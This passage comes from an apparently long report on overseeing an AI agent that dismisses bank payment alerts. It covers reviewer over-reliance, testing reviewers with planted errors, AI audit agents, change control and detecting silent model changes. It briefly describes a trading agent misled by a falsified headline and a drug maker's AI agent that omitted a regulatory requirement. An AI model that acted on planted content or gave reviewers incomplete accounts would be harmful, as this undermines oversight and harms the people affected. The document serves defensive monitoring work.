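| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 64.6% | 92% | 35% |

Physicians who already had the right answer gave it up about a third of the time, and nearly two thirds of the time when a citation supported the wrong one. The overall figure in the second row is uncertain (95% range 51% to 78%). The citations also came with the model's answers rather than being assigned at random, so the questions with citations may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a warning for the alert desk, where the agent's closing paragraph typically looks well supported because it refers to a sanctions check and a customer profile.

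Explaining an AI system's recommendations to reviewers does not reliably stop them from accepting its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, by Umerenkov and colleagues, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

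The effect on the bank's miss rate is easy to calculate. If the agent misses a share $p$ of suspicious alerts and reviewers catch a share $d$ of those misses, the desk as a whole misses

$$p\,(1-d)$$

Suppose the agent misses 1 in 200. Reviewers who caught 65% of its wrong dismissals would reduce that to about 1 in 570, and reviewers who caught 35% would reduce it to about 1 in 310. Reviewers would have to catch 80% to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. The medical percentages won't apply exactly to payment alerts, but the bank has no reason to assume that its analysts would do much better.

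Reviewing is harder when wrong dismissals are rare. Ten people could check 1,600 dismissals a day at three minutes each. If the agent barely met the bank's limit, each of them would find a real wrong dismissal about once in 250 days.

Two changes to the procedure may reduce over-reliance on the AI. The first is to have analysts decide before they see its recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they work this way. At the bank, this would take 20 minutes per alert instead of three, so it is practical for the random sample but not for every alert. The second is to make the AI's answers easier to check. The paper also cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. Showing the name the agent searched for next to the supplier's registered name, instead of a fluent paragraph, would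 let an analyst spot a mismatch in seconds.

### Purolea: nobody noticed what was missing

Errors of omission are harder to catch, because a reviewer who reads only the output has nothing to object to. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found one when it inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, in October 2025. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), states that the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records without adequately reviewing the documents.

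The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, so it had no evidence that the process reliably made what it should. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because, in the letter's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the first in which the FDA cited a drug maker for relying improperly on AI in its manufacturing duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the same letter as the fourth to mention AI.

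The investigator also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so it would very likely have failed the inspection even if it had not used AI. The case is also more an example of missing review than of careless review. If production resumes, the FDA requires an authorised person from the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output used for manufacturing duties.

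That remedy works only if the reviewer knows the requirements independently. Someone who learned the rules from the same AI agent could read every document carefully and still approve them all. The reviewer at the alert desk should therefore compare the run against the bank's own list of required checks. Otherwise a dismissal that never mentions the supplier's trading name may look complete.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

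The bank can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Drapeau argues that firms should test whether a reviewer can detect particular failures, such as a false reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. He does not consider "understands AI risk" testable. His examples translate to the alert desk like this:

| Failure | Planted version |
|---|---|
| False reference | The closing paragraph cites a sanctions check that is not among the tool calls |
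| Altered fact | The paragraph gives the importer's usual payments as €5,000–50,000, while the profile has €5,000–15,000 |
| Unsupported causal claim | The paragraph attributes a large payment to seasonal stock, though no tool result mentions it |
| Use beyond the approved purpose | The agent dismisses an alert of a type that is not on the approved list |

To these the bank should add an omission, such as a run without a risk score.

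The test works in five steps:

1. Investigators write invented alerts with one error each and record the right answer. Real alerts are unsuitable, because a reviewer who misses the error might close one.
2. The harness mixes them into the reviewer's normal queue, for example one in every 20, and keeps them out of the live case system.
3. The reviewer works at the usual pace, knowing that the bank plants errors but not where.
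4. The bank counts the errors caught, separately for each kind.
5. It also counts sound dismissals that the reviewer rejected, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

If a reviewer catches all 29 planted errors in a test, the bank can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 90% of such errors. If the test has only 14 planted errors and the reviewer catches them all, the bank can claim only 80% at the same confidence. If one alert in 20 contains a planted error, a test with 29 errors requires 580 alerts, or 29 hours of reviewing. The bank would need a separate test for each kind of error it wants to make a claim about, so it might start with false references and omissions, which could hide a missing sanctions check.

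The test will probably overstate how well reviewers catch real errors, because planted errors at one in 20 are far more common than real ones, and people look harder when they expect to find something. After the initial test, the bank could reduce the rate to one in 200, which gives each reviewer slightly less than one planted error a day. That is still enough to show over a few months whether someone's attention is slipping.

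### Qualifying a person for one version

Under Drapeau's proposal to qualify a person for one version of a system and one task, finishing a course on AI would not be enough. The person would have to meet criteria set beforehand. An entry in the bank's register might read:

> Analyst 17 is authorised to review dismissals of large first payments by version 4.2 of the alert agent. In a test completed on 2 March 2026, the analyst caught all 29 planted errors and wrongly rejected 6 of 551 sound dismissals.

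The model version belongs in the entry because a new version may fail in new ways. If version 4.2 sometimes invented sanctions checks and version 4.3 misstates amounts instead, an analyst who learned to check the tool calls might not check the amounts.

The draft EU rules for medicines call for closer monitoring of operators where a firm has tested the model less, and may require operators to review every output. Drapeau adds that a good reviewer can't make up for a system unsuited to its task, so the bank has to show that the agent can do the work before qualifying anyone to supervise the agent.

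Drapeau runs a consultancy that advises drug makers on qualifying staff, and he argues from existing factory practice, not trials. Nobody seems to have shown that firms with such a register catch more errors. The planted errors are still useful because they let the bank estimate $d$ instead of guessing it.

### Does a person have to decide?

The usual argument for having people make decisions is about responsibility. Drapeau holds that a firm can divide work between a person and a model but not the responsibility that comes with signing off, so a qualified person has to make the decision. A person can also call the importer, notice something the tools don't cover, and answer an inspector's questions.

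*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because someone can be responsible for a system without making each of its decisions. Utah's pilot works this way after the first 100 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars the company's terms of service from excluding liability for harm that the AI's output causes. The state expressly does not endorse the technology. It is unclear whether the arrangement is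 lawful. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether only licensed physicians may prescribe such treatments.

Adding a person does not guarantee better decisions. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than physicians without it, but took longer and did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone.

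For routine dismissals at the alert desk, the officials' view is more convincing. An analyst who approves 160 of them a day is signing off on decisions that they cannot properly make in three minutes each, and after a bad miss the bank may be tempted to blame that analyst instead of the design. The executive who approved the limit of 1 in 1,000 should answer for the misses, with the random sample and the planted errors as evidence.

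A person should still make the decision when an action is hard to undo and rare enough to get proper attention, such as reporting a customer to the authorities or closing an account. If the desk produced 50 such cases a day, spending an hour on each would take about six people. Holding someone accountable afterwards is a poor substitute, because it does not give a wrongly reported customer their account back.

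### What an AI reviewer can do

An AI reviewer could read all 1,600 dismissals every day without getting bored, as a person might. It is most useful for comparing free text with records, such as checking whether every fact in a closing paragraph appears in a tool result. Ordinary code is better for exact questions. For example, if the sanctions list contained a faulty entry for a week, a database search could find every run that received it.

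Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent for trading firms that works only from records it can't change. They rank confirmation from outside sources, such as a broker, as the strongest evidence and an agent's own explanation as the weakest, with internal logs and repeat tests in between. In their invented example, a trading agent buys shares after reading a falsified headline. Its records show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800, a difference an auditor would miss if it only asked the agent for its position.

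Finding the cause of a failure is much harder for AI. Ren and colleagues cite a test of methods for diagnosing failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. An investigator at the bank can use such a diagnosis as a lead, but the bank cannot report it to its regulator as the finding.

An AI reviewer may also rely too heavily on its sources. *Trusting the Tool* tests for this in language models that use a conventional scanning program to help find security flaws in code. It also tries remedies similar to those used for people, such as having the model commit to an answer before it sees the scanner's result. The bank should plant errors for its AI reviewer as well. It can run 3,000 such tests overnight, far more than any analyst could work through, but they cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought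 to plant.

The AI reviewer should not approve a dismissal based on the agent's explanation, certify its own accuracy, or decide which alerts people never see. If analysts checked only the alerts it flagged, they would never find suspicious payments that both models had missed. The bank should therefore draw its 80 daily alerts at random from all dismissals, including those the AI reviewer has passed, and hide both models' conclusions until the analyst has decided.

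## Controlling changes after approval

The bank qualifies each reviewer for one version of the agent because a new version may fail in new ways. Its other evidence is also tied to the agent it tested. A miss rate measured in March supports a dismissal in September only if the agent has not changed in ways that matter since the test. Drapeau describes the "validated state" of a drug-making process as a claim about this kind of continuity. Change control protects that continuity by requiring someone to document each change to an approved system and assess its effect on the evidence before anyone makes the change.

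### Drug factories and aircraft

A drug manufacturer that wants to replace a mixer first writes down the change and the reason for it. Its quality unit works out which earlier results depended on the old mixer, such as tests of whether the drug is spread evenly through the powder. Staff repeat those tests before the company sells anything made with the new mixer. They don't need to repeat tests that the change doesn't affect, such as those of the label printer.

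US aviation rules treat a change to an approved aircraft design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show the FAA that the altered design still meets the rules. For software, engineers follow the links between requirements, code and tests to find which tests to repeat.

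The process fails if the people who assess a change never hear of it. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as originally planned. Key FAA certification engineers later told government auditors that they had not known about this change.

A bank that uses a language-model agent may not hear about changes its vendor makes. Even when the bank changes the prompt itself, it can't trace which decisions a given sentence affects. Rewording the instructions about charities, for example, may also change decisions about furniture importers. The bank therefore has to rerun the agent and compare the results.

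### What can change in an agent

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, lists parts of such a device that may change over time, including the model, prompts, retrieval method and guardrails. The alert agent has similar parts, and the bank can't see all of them.

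| What changes | Who can see it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider, and the bank if the provider announces it | Miss rate, agreement between runs, and reviewers' ability to catch errors |
| The provider's hidden instructions or filters | The provider | The same, because the bank can't tell this from new weights |
| Serving software and chips | Whoever runs the servers | Stored alerts on both setups, then a full test if decisions get worse |
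| The bank's prompt | The bank | Stored alerts on both versions, including types the edit doesn't mention |
| Harness and gate | The bank | Ordinary software tests, and dismissals that the gate should refuse |
| Tools | The bank, or the company that supplies the data | The tool itself, then stored alerts with its new results |
| Retrieved data | The owner of each source, and the bank if it compares daily copies | Format and coverage, then stored alerts if either has changed |
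| Customers and launderers | Nobody directly | Newly labelled alerts, because old ones can't contain new behaviour |

The kinds of change in the second and third rows have already caused trouble. In 2025, changes to the hidden instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users of X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks while they made Claude's responses worse. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

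Before any retest, the bank has to decide which differences between results matter. Mandl and colleagues treat two results as equivalent if they match on every property that later steps of the process use. At the alert desk, those properties are the decision, the required checks and the name the agent searched for.

### Changes that the provider doesn't announce

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes by sending the single letter "x" to hosted models every hour. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens with each answer. These probabilities fluctuate slightly around an average, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) and found 37 suspected changes.

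The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while the 14 at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, averaged 2.2 changes a year each. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so nobody has confirmed what changed. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company that serves such a model can still compress the weights, add instructions or replace the software, so a public file does not guarantee that the model a bank uses will stay the same.

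If the provider withdraws a model, playback still works, but the bank can no longer recompute old outputs or do a live rerun on the old version. It also loses the baseline for judging the replacement, so it should compare the two models while both are available.

### Five remedies

The first remedy is a pinned version. Each request names a dated model, which the provider agrees not to change. The bank can then choose when to switch, until the provider retires that version. Drapeau expects the problem to arise in contracts before it arises in procedures, so the bank should also negotiate notice of changes and withdrawals. Thirty days' notice would be too short, because a new approval test needs 75 days of fresh alerts, which investigators then have to label. Six months with both versions available would be more realistic.

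Fixed probe questions can reveal changes that the provider doesn't announce. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which a model is almost exactly balanced between two next tokens:

1. They send many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. They send five of these prompts 50 times each and record how often each answer appears.
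3. They later send each prompt three more times. Even a slight change to the model usually tips the balance, so one of the answers disappears.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at 8. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

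A wider search found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method needs a low temperature and a visible first token, so it may not work on a model that hides its reasoning or has no temperature setting. The bank could use stored alerts as probes instead. These cost more to run, but they test the decisions the bank cares about.

| Remedy | What the bank gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
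| Pinned version | It chooses when to switch | Instructions or servers may change, and the version will eventually retire |
| Contractual notice | Time to test a replacement | The provider may not notice its own fault, or may not report it |
| Fixed probes | A warning, often within a day | They don't identify the cause or show whether the model is worse |
| Stored weights | A chance to recompute old runs | The bank also needs the old software and a suitable GPU, and a closed model's owner has to agree |
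| Self-hosting | Control over the weights, instructions and servers | It costs more, and the best model for the task may not be available |

A bank that buys access should use the first three together, because each makes up for a weakness in the others.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A significant change normally requires a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe future changes in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends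 that a plan have three parts.

| Part | What it contains | Equivalent for the alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, with reasons | "Add up to ten examples to the prompt" |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and release procedures | Which stored alerts to run, how much worse the result may be, and who approves the release |
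| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Whether new examples could cause more wrong dismissals |

Before releasing a change, a manufacturer checks whether the change is on the list and whether it has followed the protocol. If both are true, it documents and releases the change. If not, it will probably need a new application. If the altered device fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

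The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that warns staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model meets that condition and the manufacturer can release it. In another, the model also predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer must submit a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan doesn't cover it.

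The FDA recommends testing each new version of a device against both the original and the last modified version. A bank should do the same. If each update were tested only against the one before and allowed to be half a percentage point less accurate, accuracy could fall five points over ten updates without any of them failing.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way to notify users and an impact assessment.

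### Could such a plan cover a general-purpose model?

The FDA hasn't decided how to regulate changes to generative AI-enabled medical devices after approval. Its August discussion paper is not draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from records in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before each change. Change control plans are one possibility for changes that the manufacturer can anticipate. The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model. It received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

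The plans suit changes that the manufacturer designs and schedules, such as a prompt edit or a new threshold. They work poorly for a provider's next model, because the manufacturer can't describe the training data or explain why the provider changed the model. The manufacturer could define the change as "switch to the next pinned version" and rely only on tests of the results. That seems defensible for a narrow task with plenty of labelled cases, like sorting alerts, but much less so for a chatbot that answers any medical question. The plans can't cover an unannounced change, because the protocol requires the new version to pass its tests before patients encounter it.

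The FDA has also suggested a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. This might fill some of the gaps in information about the model's training. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their products are safe and effective.

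The bank can write its own plan of this kind without a regulator's permission. The executive who approved the miss limit could approve the list of changes and their tests, and would also decide on any change not on the list.

### Twelve different decisions

Suppose the provider of the bank's model releases a new version. The bank freezes the tools' data and runs both versions on 500 stored alerts drawn at random from recent traffic. The two versions reach different decisions on 12 of the alerts.

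The 488 alerts can't show which version is better, because both versions were right or both were wrong on each of them. If the alerts have no reliable labels yet, investigators need to decide only the other 12, without being told which version gave which answer. That takes four hours, compared with 167 for all 500. Suppose the new version is wrong on 9 of the 12 and the old version on the other 3.

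If the two were equally good, each of these alerts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that the new version would be wrong on at least $b$ of $n$ differing alerts is then

$$P = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=b}^{n}\binom{n}{k}$$

This is a one-sided form of McNemar's exact test.

| New version wrong | Old version wrong | Probability of a result at least this bad if they are equally good |
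|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 61% |
| 8 | 4 | 19% |
| 9 | 3 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.9% |

A 9-to-3 split falls just short of showing, by the usual 5% standard, that the new version is worse. But it doesn't justify installing the new version either, and the bank should test more alerts.

It should also run the old version twice to see how often its decisions change. If 10 decisions differ between those runs, most of the 12 differences between the old and new versions are probably ordinary variation. The test still works, because ordinary variation favours neither version if they are equally accurate.

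### What 500 alerts can't show

Even a 6 to 6 split wouldn't show that the versions are equally good. At 95% confidence, the new version could still be about 1.1 percentage points less accurate, which would mean 23 more wrong decisions a day. The bank should set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before the test, as in the FDA's patient monitor example. To rule out a loss of half a percentage point, it would need about 2,600 alerts, assuming that the versions kept differing at the same rate and those differences split evenly.

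The bank learns even less from the test about missed payments, because only about 10 of the 500 alerts are suspicious. A new version that missed 5% of suspicious alerts would still catch all ten 60% of the time. A single miss would be much more informative, since a version exactly at the limit would miss even one of the ten only about 1% of the time. The bank should therefore stop the release if the new version wrongly dismisses any suspicious alert that the old version caught, whatever the overall count.

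It can do better by using alerts it already has. It has 2,995 labelled suspicious alerts from the approval test, and the agent could process them all in a little over eight hours at ten seconds each. But some of those alerts may be in the new model's training data, and none involves a newer type of payment.

To test the new version on recent alerts, the bank can run it alongside the old one for several weeks without acting on the new version's decisions. If the two versions disagree as often as in the first test, investigators will have 48 alerts a day to decide, which is work for two people. The comparison shows whether the new version is worse than the old one, but not whether either meets the limit, because nobody examines the alerts that both dismiss.

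### Watching for drift

An agent can get worse even if nobody changes it, because its inputs, or the right answers to them, can change gradually. This is called drift, and it makes earlier test results less relevant. For example, money launderers may switch to instant payments, or a data supplier may stop covering some countries.

The number of dismissals is the easiest figure to monitor, but it is almost useless for finding suspicious payments the agent has missed. Suppose the agent dismisses an average of 1,600 alerts a day, and the total normally stays between 1,550 and 1,650. If it began to dismiss all 40 suspicious alerts each day as well, the total would rise to about 1,640 and would not set off an alarm.

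The number of forwarded alerts that analysts report is more useful, because it would fall from about 40 a day to zero. But if the agent missed only 5% of suspicious alerts, the number would fall to 38. It already varies by about 6 from day to day, so the bank might need three months to notice the drop. The daily random sample of dismissals would probably turn up a miss much sooner.

The bank also needs to know whether the agent has changed or the conditions it works in have. It can run the same stored alerts every week with frozen data and compare the results with those on newly labelled alerts. If the agent does worse only on the new alerts, the customers, the launderers or the data have probably changed. If it also does worse on the stored ones, the likely cause is the model, the servers or the bank's own software. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative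 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that device makers, too, may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

### When to roll back

Rolling back means returning to the last approved configuration. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether they need criteria for this. The bank should write its criteria before each release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. It might roll back in any of these cases:

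- The random sample turns up a wrong dismissal in the first month. An agent exactly at the limit would cause this only about 6% of the time.
- Decisions on the stored alerts get worse and nobody can explain why.
- Invalid outputs or gate refusals double from one week to the next.

To roll back, the bank has to restore the old prompt, tools and gate rules along with the old model, because it tested them together. If the provider has retired that model, the bank needs a second model that has passed the same tests, or enough analysts to take over the queue. Rolling back won't help if the cause lies outside the agent. For example, if the sanctions data has stopped covering a country, the old version will miss the same names.

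The new version's past decisions stand until someone checks them. After ten days it would have dismissed about 16,000 alerts, which would take more than 5,300 hours to re-examine. The bank can instead run the old version on all of them and re-examine only those where its decision differs. At the rate in the first test, that would be about 384 alerts, or 128 hours' work. This comparison would miss any errors that both versions made, so the bank should also re-examine a random sample of the alerts that both dismissed.
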